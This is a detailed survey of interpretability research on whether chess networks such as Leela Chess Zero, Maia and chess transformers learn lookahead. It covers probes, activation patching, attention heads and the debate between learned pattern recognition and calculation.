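To judge rook to h4, a player has to consider what the rook would do from there. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that could help the network do this. In a "knight head", each square attends mainly to the squares a knight's move away, and "bishop heads" and "rook heads" do the same for those pieces' moves. By inspecting attention patterns in random positions, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

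They left out the other pieces for practical reasons. Few of their puzzles begin with a king move. Pawns capture differently from how they advance, and separate heads seem to handle the two kinds of move. The network has at most a handful of queen heads and probably combines rook and bishop heads to handle queen moves.

If the network uses these heads to work out the consequences of the 3rd move, then cutting the connections out of that move's target square should hurt its performance. The experiment cut them only in the heads that match the piece making the move, and it kept the connection from the target back to the move's source square. In the knight puzzle, where the rook moves from d4 to h4, this would mean taking the 29 rook heads and zeroing every weight through which another square except d4 receives information from h4. This left the network able to represent the rook's move while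 making it harder to compute what the rook would do on h4.

The experiment used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, because otherwise there might be little left to work out. The knight puzzle ends in mate on the 3rd move, so it illustrates the procedure but was not part of the test. In 60% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5.

The researchers also cut the connections out of the same square in the heads for other types of piece. This had little effect, though it should have done similar damage if Leela needed the square for some general reason. Cutting the connections out of a random square also did little. The damage therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece that will move there, which a rule about the importance of certain squares would not explain.

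This result involves more heads than the one for L12H12 but is less specific. For a rook move, the experiment removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total. Any of these weights may serve purposes other than lookahead, since a network also needs to know which squares a piece attacks now. Some may lead to the 1st-move target, in which case removing them would block information about the 3rd move from reaching that square, as well as the calculation of its consequences.

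These experiments all measure the output of the policy head. The researchers repeated them with the value head, using the log-odds of a win, and found much the same pattern. L12H12 was about as important for the value head's output as for the choice of move. This is unsurprising, because the researchers intervened in the main body of the network, which the policy and value heads share.

### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

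The interventions show that the 3rd-move target matters, but they don't show that the activations identify the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict that move from the activations. They modelled the probe on the attention head L12H12, whose attention weights often single out the 3rd-move target when the 1st-move target is receiving information.

The probe starts from the 1st-move target, t₁, which the researchers can read from Leela's output. It then gives every square y a probability of being the 3rd-move target, t₃:

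Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_t₁) + c ).

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y after a given layer, and h_t₁ is the corresponding list for the 1st-move target, t₁. The matrices U and V and the constant c are learned. U reduces the activations on y to 32 numbers, and V does the same for t₁. The probe takes the dot product of the two shorter lists to score square y, and the softmax turns the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe combines the activations on g6 with those on each square, and h4 should get the highest score.

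This probe is bilinear, meaning that its score is linear in each square's activations when the other square's activations are fixed. It can detect a relation between two squares, which a probe applied to each square separately could not.

A further probe of the same form, with its own matrices, identifies the square that the piece comes from:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y( (U′ h_y)ᵀ (V′ h_t₃) + c′ ).

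The researchers trained this probe with the correct t₃ but tested it with the t₃ that the other probe predicted. To predict the rook's move, the other probe would have to output h4, and this one would then have to output d4.

The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the accuracy comes from what Leela has learned. Random guessing among 64 squares would be less than 2% accurate, so even a random network preserves some useful information, presumably about where the pieces stand.

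Sandmann and colleagues repeated the test on the original T82, before Jenner and colleagues trained it further. Probes reached 90% accuracy on 23,601 puzzles that met the same criteria, so the extra training doesn't account for the result.

The high accuracy depends partly on the choice of puzzles. Leela solves all of them, and the opponent's reply is nearly forced, so the 3rd move is predictable in principle. In a position with several good replies, there might be no single 3rd move for the activations to represent.

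The comparison with random weights also doesn't rule out that the probe could be making a prediction that Leela itself never makes, by combining facts about the current position in Leela's activations, such as which squares the enemy king can't defend. Jenner told Filan that he would find the probe's result very suggestive on its own but would not know how to interpret it. His team also tried subtracting the direction found by the probe from the activations. This often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes of similar size. They had no experiment in which adding a direction made Leela choose a different move in order to reach a different future position.

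The case for lookahead therefore rests on the probe and the interventions together. The probe identifies the same square that matters most in the middle layers and that L12H12 takes information from. This would be an odd coincidence if the network did not represent the move. How general the underlying calculation is remains a separate question.

### The same sacrifice in a newer network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used a different method on BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They trained simplified replacements for its attention heads and perceptrons that split the calculation in each layer into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as the presence of an enemy knight. The researchers then removed one feature at a time and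 recorded which later features and move probabilities changed.

They applied this to a position in which a knight sacrifice on g6 prepares mate by a rook on h4. Features that represent rook attacks were active on h4, and information from them reached g6 through several other features, including one in layer 14. Information moved in the same direction in T82, from the square of the future mate to the square of the current move. Other features represented the black pawn's control of g6. The opponent's reply depends on this control, so BT4 may represent something about the second move that patching did not detect in T82.

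In another position, the opponent threatened mate on h7, and the network found a knight move that defended the square. Information again passed from h7, where the defence would take effect, to the square where the knight would land.

These are individual examples, and the replacements only approximate the original components. But Lin and colleagues found information about the mate on h4 without having to choose a future move in advance and train a probe for it. A test over 1,000 random positions also supports the assumption that information about a move is found on its source and target squares. The features that influenced the chosen move became increasingly concentrated on those squares, and by layer 14 nearly all the influence came from them. This test covered only the current move, and the assumption that future moves follow the same pattern rests on the puzzle experiments.

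### What the study leaves open

Jenner and colleagues looked for only one line of play in each puzzle, the principal variation, so their results are evidence of lookahead but not of search. Jenner notes in his post that a network might follow a single promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line turned out badly. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) covers later experiments on the same network, which address competing lines and moves further ahead.

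The results also come from a small, selected set of positions, so they are evidence that lookahead occurs but do not measure how often. The first version of the paper called them "an existence proof" of learned lookahead. Jenner told Filan that he suspects some lookahead takes place in every position but has little influence where simpler rules already give the answer, though he has not tested this. He and his colleagues also caution that chess may favour lookahead more than other tasks do.

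The researchers don't have a full account of Leela's algorithm. Piece-movement heads probably have many simpler uses, and heads other than L12H12 may also carry information back from future moves. The experiments start with a 3rd move that the researchers already know and show that Leela depends on information about it, but they don't explain how Leela picks out that move from the others it might consider.

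## Leela Chess Zero: longer lines and competing lines

Leela's choice of move often depends on information about its own next move, the 3rd in the line. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz tested whether the network also computes further ahead than that, and whether it compares several lines of play instead of following one. The paper uses the same T82 network as Jenner and colleagues and much the same methods.

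### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

The earlier results depended on whether the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move. Longer lines allow many more such combinations, and averaging over all of them could hide an effect that occurs in only some. Cruz therefore labelled each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, numbering the squares from 1 in the order they first appear.

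In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, White's knight lands on g6 (1), Black's pawn captures it there (1), and White's rook gives mate on h4 (2), so the label is 112. If all three moves land on different squares, the label is 123. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures on one square, then on another, and the player moves to a third.

For lines of three and five moves, Cruz used the roughly 22,000 puzzles from the earlier study. He also collected about 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves. These were scarce, so he relaxed the criteria by allowing the weak comparison network to give the correct 1st move a probability of up to 20% and by no longer requiring the opponent's reply to be obvious. Leela still had to give each of the first three moves a probability of at least 50%, but he set no such threshold for the 5th and 7th moves. Weak results for those moves may therefore come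 partly from puzzles whose final moves Leela would not find. A further set contains 609 puzzles with two good first moves.

### The 5th and 7th moves

The 7th move in the line is the player's fourth and comes six turns after the current move. Cruz describes this as looking "up to seven moves ahead", which counts the current move.

Cruz trained probes to read the landing square of each future move from Leela's activations. In puzzles labelled 1123456, accuracy fell with distance, and for the 7th move it was only slightly better than for a network with random weights. In 12345 puzzles, probes could also read the opponent's moves with high accuracy. The 4th move was harder to read than the 5th, which would be odd if the network worked through the line one move at a time, because the player's 5th move usually depends on the opponent's 4th. Cruz suggests that Leela represents the opponent's moves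 less directly than its own.

A comparison with random weights may also be too lenient. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. They trained an image-editing model to mark the next move on a picture of a chessboard, then trained probes to find the squares of the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when the correct squares rank near the top. For the follow-up, the probe scored 47.1%, against 2.5% for chance. But a probe given only a description of the board and the correct first move scored 41.4%, so most of the first probe's score did not require the model to have computed the follow-up. The gain of 5.7 points is reliable but small. The probe for Leela's 7th move barely passes even the easier comparison with random weights, so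 it is poor evidence that the network represents that move.

Patching gives similar results. Replacing the activations on the 5th-move square noticeably lowers the log-odds of the correct 1st move in most five-move patterns. The effect for the 7th-move square is small, and Cruz concludes that this move is probably at the limit of what the network can compute. Patching a separate square for the opponent's 2nd or 4th move again has little effect in any pattern. The evidence for lookahead to the 5th move is therefore fairly good, since probes and patching agree, but the evidence for the 7th is tentative.

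Success on long puzzles is a less direct measure of lookahead depth. Lin and colleagues tested BT4, the newer Leela network, on checkmate puzzles without search. Its accuracy was 99.6% for mate in one, 97.0% for mate in two, 89.0% for mate in three, 77.6% for mate in four and 70.7% for mate in five. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides, but a network can sometimes find the first move without computing the other eight, for example when that move is the most forceful check available.

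Razlighi and colleagues separated difficulty from depth by recording how deep Stockfish had to search before it chose the correct move. Their image model found 48.0% of the first moves that needed a depth of 2 or 3, and 39.3% of those that needed 10 to 30. If the model had to search as deep as Stockfish, its accuracy should have fallen much more at the greater depths. A simple rule that plays a mate, the best capture or a check, in that order, still found 24.1% of the deepest group. So BT4's 70.7% accuracy on mates in five doesn't show that it looks nine moves ahead.

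### The same heads at different distances

Cruz found a pattern in which of the future moves matter. It concerns any three consecutive moves by the player, the opponent and the player again. He labels their landing squares A, B and C, in order, and measures the effect of patching C.

| Pattern | What happens | Example for the 3rd move | Example for the 5th move | Effect of patching C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
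| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The order is the same for the 3rd and 5th moves. For the 7th, ACC still has the weakest effect, but AAC and ABC are about equal.

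The attention head L12H12, which carries information from the 3rd-move square to the 1st-move square, follows a similar rule. In 11223 puzzles, it also carries information from the 5th-move square to the 1st- and 3rd-move squares. In a few seven-move patterns, it carries a little information from the 7th-move square to the 1st-move square. The rule has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the last three moves form an AAC pattern, but the head still mainly connects the 3rd move to the 1st.

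A head that does similar work at several distances suggests that the network has learned a general operation for bringing information about a later move back to an earlier one. Such an operation could help with lines of different lengths without separate training for each. The network could instead have learned a separate mechanism for each distance. For example, one set of weights might detect sacrifices that lead to an advantage on the 3rd move, and another might detect those that do so on the 5th.

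This does not show that Leela calculates a line step by step. L12H12 performs all its transfers at the same time, so it cannot move information from the 5th move to the 3rd and then on to the 1st. A later head would have to make the second transfer, and only two layers remain after layer 12. The direct connection from the 5th move to the 1st needs only one transfer, but the network must then have computed the relevance of the 5th move by layer 12.

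Like L12H12, L12H17 carries information from the 3rd-move square to the 1st-move square, but it has little effect in three-move puzzles and matters mainly in longer ones. It has more effect than L12H12 in puzzles of type 11231, where the player's 5th move returns to the square of the 1st. L12H12 has more effect when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 has more effect when it does not. Leela therefore seems to have several specialised routes for information about future moves. No single head stands out in puzzles of types 122 and 123, so how this information reaches the 1st move in those puzzles is unknown.

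### Two good first moves

To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, Leela also had to give a probability of at least 70% to the reply and to its own follow-up. The 1st and 3rd moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, so that patching one square would not affect two of these moves. He excluded lines ending in mate because Leela seems to process them differently. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified, and his published patching results cover 267 of them.

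In this experiment, A is the main line and B is the alternative, and the altered boards spoil both first moves. Patching B's 1st-move square consistently makes Leela more likely to play line A, which is unsurprising because the policy head computes B's logit partly from that square. Patching B's 3rd-move square also often raises the odds of A's first move. This result is more informative because the policy head does not use that square for either first move. Similarly, patching A's 3rd-move square often raises the odds of B's first move.

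The likely explanation is that Leela rates B's first move lower when the follow-up looks worse. If so, Leela uses a possible future move to judge a current move even when another is about equally attractive. Jenner and colleagues had this kind of evidence for only one line per puzzle.

The result bears on search, because search means comparing lines. But the comparison may take place only at the very end of the network. When two moves share nearly all the probability, the log-odds of A are approximately

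log-odds(A) ≈ z_A − z_B,

where z_A and z_B are the logits of the two first moves. Suppose both moves start at 50% and patching lowers z_B by 0.5 without changing z_A. The log-odds of A then rise by 0.5, and its probability rises to 62%. Nothing in the network's main body has to relate one line to the other, because the softmax function converts B's loss into A's gain. Cruz reports log-odds, which can't distinguish this from a case in which the network raises A's own logit because B has become worse. Measuring the two logits separately would help.

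His other results mostly suggest that Leela keeps the two lines separate. L12H12 carried information from the 3rd move to the 1st within each line, with no significant connection between lines. However, in a handful of positions that Cruz constructed by hand, where two different first moves both lead to mate on the 3rd move, the head also connected the 3rd move of one line to the 1st move of the other. In one of these positions, Leela chose neither mate.

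Jenner described to Filan a small unpublished experiment that tests comparison more directly. His team set up a few puzzles with two ways to start a winning sequence and tracked the network's evaluation of the position. The evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one winning move, but when they interfered with both, the network no longer evaluated the position as won. Jenner compared this to a logical "or", or to taking the maximum of the two lines, as a search program does when the player can choose between them.

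The softmax over moves can't explain that result, because it does not affect the value output. A simpler explanation is that a winning probability cannot exceed 100%, so if each line adds strong evidence of a win, removing one may barely lower the estimate. The network could produce this pattern by adding up evidence, without taking a maximum. Jenner's team did not develop the test into a full experiment because it was hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

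### Separate pathways in BT4

Lin and colleagues also used their sparse replacement layers, which are simplified versions of BT4's layers, to study competing moves. BT4 has 15 layers, like T82, but is wider, with 1,024 numbers per square and 32 attention heads per layer.

For every square, a replacement layer scores 16,384 features, keeps the 30 with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a fixed direction in the activations, and the sum of the 30 directions, weighted by their scores, approximates the original layer's output. In the attention replacements, each feature can also be traced to the other squares that contributed to it.

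A reasoning pathway is the network of features whose removal most affects the probability of one candidate move. An arrow connects one feature to a later one if removing the first changes the second's activation by more than 10%. The replacements account for more than 60% of the variation in every layer's output, but the attention replacements fit less well in the middle layers, so a pathway may omit part of the calculation.

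In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%. It prefers to capture a knight on g7 with a pawn (35.8%), and gives 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. Lin and colleagues traced several considerations behind the mating move:

- **The bishop that protects the queen.** A white bishop on d3 guards h7, so the black king cannot take the queen. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection lowered the mate's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting the three features at twice their normal strength lowered it to 0.7%, though such a strong change may produce activations that never occur in normal play.
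- **The rook that cannot capture it.** Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 if the knight on g7 were not in the way. One feature marks the squares that an opposing rook defends along its row, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the mate's probability fell to 9.3%.
- **An unrelated pawn.** Removing White's own pawn on g2 from the board raised the mate's probability to 91.7%, although the pawn plays no part in the mate. Removing only the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%.

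The bishop and the rook matter because of what Black could do after the capture. BT4 therefore uses information relevant to the opponent's reply, whereas patching did not detect any use of such information in T82. But "this bishop guards h7" is also a fact about the current board, so BT4 could use it without representing the reply as a future move.

Lin and colleagues attribute the pawn's effect to BT4 giving too much weight to defence. They argue that with the pawn in place, BT4 evaluates its queen and king as secure and favours forceful moves less. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because weakening a feature that tracks whether the queen is protected raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 points, a small part of the jump from 29% to 91%. The example also shows that a network can represent the reasons for a winning move and still rank another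 move higher, as Sandmann and colleagues found in many T82 puzzles.

Lin and colleagues compared the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves over many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. It fell to 1.63%, or about three shared features, in positions where BT4 was confident, with its first choice at least 80 percentage points more likely than its second. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17%.

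Lin and colleagues also measured how much removing an earlier feature changes the activation of a later one. In confident positions, the change averaged 67.1% when both features belonged to the same move's pathway and 1.8% when they belonged to different pathways. They conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

The figures for confident positions are the most striking but probably the least reliable. If the first choice leads by 80 percentage points, the second can't have a probability above 10%. The researchers say elsewhere that they mainly study moves above 25%, because results for less likely moves are noisier. When BT4's top two moves were within 20 points of each other, the overlap was still only 8.39%. It rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Some of the separation may arise because different moves involve different pieces and squares, which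 would also be true in a network that used only rules of thumb.

Leela could still compare moves that it evaluates in separate pathways. MCTS also evaluates different positions separately, and its program then compares their scores. Leela's softmax could do the same for the available moves. This would count as search if each move's score depended on what may happen after it. Lin and colleagues did not test for that dependence when they measured overlap, but Cruz's patching of the 3rd-move squares provides some evidence of it in T82. Together, the two studies support a limited form of search, in which the network scores at least two current moves partly by their follow-ups and then favours the one with the higher score.

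A search program also compares options further down each line to find the opponent's best reply and the best follow-up to each reply. The published experiments provide little evidence that Leela does this. Cruz selected positions with one likely reply and one likely follow-up in each line, so the network had few later choices to compare.

### Playing strength and layer depth

Another way to study depth is to change how well a network plays without changing its weights. Maia-3, the model trained to predict human moves, allows this because it takes the players' ratings as an input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) raised the input rating from 700, a beginner's level, to 2500 and recorded which layers the network used.

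He ablated each of the 128 attention heads in a version with eight layers and measured how much the logit of a chosen move changed. He used the logit because a move's probability also depends on the scores of the other moves. If m_l is the total size of the changes caused by heads in layer l, the average depth is

D = Σ_l (l × m_l) / Σ_l m_l.

A higher D means that heads in later layers account for a larger share of the effect. Litman began with forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, D rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. D increased at every 100-point step.

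Litman points out that human players plan further ahead as they become more expert, but his other results count against Maia-3 doing the same at higher ratings. Quiet moves, which attack and capture nothing, also shifted to later layers. Blunders shifted later too, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even as the network became less likely to play them.

He also compared puzzles of different lengths. He subtracted the shift for the network's best other move in each position to isolate the shift specific to the solution. The remaining shift was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. It was 0.10 for very long puzzles without a mate. If later layers corresponded to later moves, the shift should have been larger for mate in three than for mate in one.

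For knight forks, one head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential at higher ratings. The head in layer 5 often connected a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could attack it and another piece. Another possible explanation is therefore that the network relies more on specialised calculations at higher ratings without considering more moves.

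Stronger play may not require the network to represent more about the position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied the earlier Maia-2 in positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and accuracy hardly changed with the rating. They then retrained only the final output layer, with a separate version for each concept. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network therefore already had much of the information needed for the better move when it played badly.

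Jiao and colleagues probed for facts about the current board, not for future moves, so Maia-2 may still look further ahead at higher ratings. Researchers could test this by repeating the 3rd- and 5th-move experiments on the same positions at different ratings.

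## Calculation or recognised patterns

Leela's choice of move depends on information about later moves, but the network may never work through those moves. It might instead recognise patterns that span several moves, as an experienced player sees a familiar mate at a glance. The forum author p.b. proposed this in a 2024 comment on Jenner's post about the study by Jenner and colleagues.

p.b. used the puzzle in which White gives up a knight on g6 so that a rook can give mate on h4. A network might first learn that the knight move is often right when the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It would then sometimes recommend the sacrifice when it doesn't work. Further training would add exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

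The finished pattern needs information about h4 and h6, so patching would disrupt it just as it would disrupt a calculation. p.b. therefore argued that these methods can't distinguish pattern recognition from calculation, even in principle. If no game in the training data had included a piece that could block this mate, a network that recognises patterns would miss the block, but a network that calculates could still find it by combining what it had learned about bishop moves and checks.

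### Between a lookup table and a tree search

A lookup table stores a move for each position in its training data and does not look ahead, even if a search produced every entry. Exhaustive tree search plays out every line and needs only the rules. Cases between these two are harder to classify.

A fork detector checks whether a knight on some square would attack the king and queen at once. It can work anywhere on the board, but it uses only the geometry of the position and represents no later move. A detector for "sacrifice, recapture, mate" does not look ahead if it matches a stored arrangement of pieces. But if one of its conditions is that the rook can reach h4 and leave the king no escape, it uses the consequences of a future move. That is enough for lookahead in the broad sense, even though the detector handles only one type of combination. A more general routine would compose moves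 by working out what each piece can do after the previous move, even on boards unlike any in training.

| Mechanism | Unfamiliar positions | Data needed | Longer lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Fails on any board it has not stored | One entry per position | No harder than short lines |
| Fork detector | Finds forks on new boards | Examples of forks | Ignores everything after the fork |
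| "Sacrifice, recapture, mate" detector | Misses defences absent from training | Many examples of the pattern and its exceptions | Needs a new pattern for each longer line |
| Routine that composes moves | Handles new combinations of familiar moves | Examples of the parts and of how they combine | Gets harder with each move, up to a limit |
| Exhaustive tree search | Handles any legal position | Only the rules | Cost multiplies with each move |

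Jenner replied that these mechanisms lie on a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for only one set of squares, or it could learn a mechanism that also covers the mirror image with the king on a8. It could learn more generally that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture on g6, which would help with sacrifices of other pieces too. What it learns about blocking a mate on h4 might extend to the whole h-file, to every rook mate, or to mates by bishops. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads that seem to do the same work in many positions.

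p.b. accepted that Leela has general components for working out which squares a piece can reach, but saw them as material for patterns. On this view, a network can compute that the bishop reaches h6 and still not use this fact to reject the sacrifice. p.b. proposed a test that would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. The trainer would remove one tactical theme from the mate-prediction data but leave it in the move data. A network that looks ahead could use the moves it had learned to find the mate, while one that relies on patterns would not connect this theme with mate. Jenner expected a network to pass if the theme was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. He also pointed out that the result would depend on how much computation the two predictions shared.

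BT4, the newer Leela network, has features that fit each account. Lin and colleagues wrote rules for what several features seemed to represent and measured how well each feature's activity matched its rule. One feature marks squares that a player's knight can reach, and 100% of its activations fit the rule. A composing routine would need general components of this kind. Another feature seems to mark positions in which a check forces the player to lose a rook or queen, a pattern that spans several moves. Of its activations, 71.5% fit the rule, but it was active in only 11.6% of the cases that the rule covers, so it may represent a narrower pattern than the rule describes.

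The effect of adding layers is another, weaker clue. A network that calculates a line one move at a time needs several layers in sequence, so more layers might let it look further ahead. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small chess transformer while holding the number of weights constant. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The gains up to 8 layers are compatible with lookahead, but recognising complicated patterns also takes several layers. Accuracy did not improve beyond 16 layers, which suggests that the network did not learn to use the extra layers for longer calculations.

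### Composed problems

p.b. later tested Leela on chess compositions, which are problems that people invent instead of taking from games. These positions look unusual, so a network that relies on familiar patterns should find them difficult. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424.

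In many of these problems, White has an overwhelming advantage and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

The test compared Leela's choice of move with its value output, which estimates the probability of winning. That estimate should be high if the network chooses the first move because it has computed the mate, but might be only moderate if the move merely looks promising.

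Leela picked the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, and it solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones. Its estimate of White's winning chances averaged about 40% in the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and about 30% in those it didn't. Even on solved problems, the estimate fell towards zero when White was far behind in material, although White had a forced win in every one.

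p.b. concluded that Leela recognises that a position has attacking potential without working out the winning line. The results would also fit a mixture of patterns and occasional lookahead, p.b. conceded, but not one in which deliberate calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's success.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard for Leela, and that many of its correct answers were natural first moves that it found partly by luck. His study had removed such cases by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve, so a correct answer to one of the remaining puzzles was better evidence that Leela had detected the tactic. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected critics to object that p.b. had selected puzzles that such networks are bad at, and then shown that a bigger network was bad at them too.

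That objection applies to a test of how many problems Leela can solve, but it matters less for explaining why Leela gets a problem right. One could keep only the problems that Leela solves and the weak network doesn't, then look at Leela's estimates of its winning chances. If they stayed near 40%, lucky first moves would be a much less convincing explanation.

### What the two sets of puzzles can show

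The effect of depth in p.b.'s data is hard to interpret because the composers chose the positions. p.b. suggests that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to create something beautiful in. On ordinary mate puzzles, BT4 shows the opposite trend, with accuracy falling as the mate gets longer. Looking only a few moves ahead would also give a network little help on a mate in six or a mate in nine, so it need not do worse on the longer one.

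The winning estimates are stronger evidence against calculation, especially for mates in two. These mates come on the third move, within the lookahead range that Jenner's team reported, so Leela's estimates should have been close to 100% if it had computed them. The distributions for solved and unsolved problems also looked much alike, so the average of 40% does not seem to include a large group of problems with estimates near 100%.

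Two features of the compositions may explain part of this result. Composed mates in two often begin with a quiet move that allows many replies, each leading to a different mate, so following one line is not enough to establish a win. In Jenner's puzzles, by contrast, there is one obvious reply. The standard T82 network also receives the seven preceding positions as input, as Sandmann and colleagues note, but a composition has no preceding game. The missing positions could have lowered Leela's performance unless p.b. used the version that Jenner's team had trained to play without them.

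A wrong answer is less informative, because T82 sometimes finds the right move in its middle layers but then outputs a different one. The compositions therefore show that Leela doesn't calculate reliably in unfamiliar positions, but they can't show that it never calculates in ordinary games. Jenner's puzzles can show that lookahead occurs, but they can't measure how much of Leela's strength depends on it.

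Jenner and p.b. disagree less than their titles suggest. Jenner thinks it plausible that lookahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects that most of its weights store knowledge and patterns. p.b. argues mainly against search and reasoning, and acknowledges that Jenner's team claimed only lookahead. They still disagree about whether a general algorithm differs in kind from a very broad pattern. p.b. expects a network that learns such an algorithm to discard much of its stored knowledge, as small networks sometimes do on toy tasks. Jenner sees no such turning point, arguing that a network needs less stored knowledge as soon as it does anything more general than look up positions.

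### An apparent fork detector in Maia-3

A series of posts on Maia-3, the model of human play, shows how an intervention can seem to reveal a specific pattern detector. *Fork around and find out part 2* (Litman, 2026) studies knight forks of the king and queen in a version with 5 million weights. Removing attention head 5 in layer 5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, and in 62 of 100 positions the fork was no longer the model's first choice. Removing any other head in the same layer lowered the logit by at most 0.14.

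Litman also tested whether the model treats the fork as one pattern or as two attacks. He removed the queen so that the knight only gave check, moved the king so that the knight only attacked the queen, and did both. He then calculated

I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither,

where each term is the move's logit in that version of the position. If the model merely adds the two attacks together, I is zero. A special bonus for forks would make it positive. It stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end, so the model builds its preference for the fork mostly from separate parts.

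*Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) used further controls to reject the idea that the head detects forks. Removing the head changed the logits of pawn forks by only +0.10 on average, but it had larger effects on knight moves that fork nothing. The logits of bad knight moves that created no new attack rose by 0.78, while those of good ones that created a serious threat fell by 0.67. The head therefore seems to raise or lower the logits of knight moves according to how useful they are.

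The original ablation correctly showed that the head matters for knight forks, but it was a mistake to infer the head's function from a test of only knight forks. The evidence for L12H12, the Leela head that carries information from the 3rd-move square to the 1st-move square, has a similar weakness, because L12H12's largest effects come from puzzles where both sides move to the same square.

### Pins and a placebo direction

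*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a related problem with patching. It examines absolute pins in the largest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained. A piece is absolutely pinned if moving it would expose its own king to attack, so the rules forbid the move.

A linear probe detected pins much better than three baseline probes: one on a plain description of the board, one on an untrained network and one trained on random labels. Changing the activations along a pin direction, based on the average difference between positions with and without a pin, changed the network's estimate of the winning chances. On its own, this result might suggest that the network uses the pin representation to evaluate positions.

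They repeated the intervention with a placebo direction for a broader concept, the alignment of a king with a rook, bishop or queen that could attack along that line. Every absolute pin involves such an alignment, which can also occur without a pin. The placebo had a larger effect at the same strength. The two directions were almost at right angles, so the placebo did not just duplicate the pin direction. The size of the pin direction's effect therefore does not show that the network's evaluation depends on pins in particular.

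The effect on play was also small. The intervention often shifted the network's prediction from one range of winning chances to another but rarely changed the recommended move. In both the largest network and a much smaller one, the probe worked best at a different layer from the one where patching had the most effect.

Experimenters often compare a direction with random ones, but most random directions may represent nothing in the network. A larger effect than theirs shows only that the chosen direction matters in some way. Comparing it with the direction for a closely related concept is a harder test, and can show whether the effect is specific to the intended concept.

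This problem affects the Leela study less because it copied activations from real altered boards and included controls for other squares and for the wrong type of piece. But a square can be important to a familiar mating pattern without being where the network plans to move a piece. A more closely matched control would be a square where the same piece could give a harmless check.

### Unusual boards and changed rules

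Tests on unfamiliar boards address p.b.'s prediction more directly. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish's preferred moves. From the training set of about 528 million positions, they removed the 2.5 million that are possible only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour.

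| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the excluded material | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Rooks and up to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

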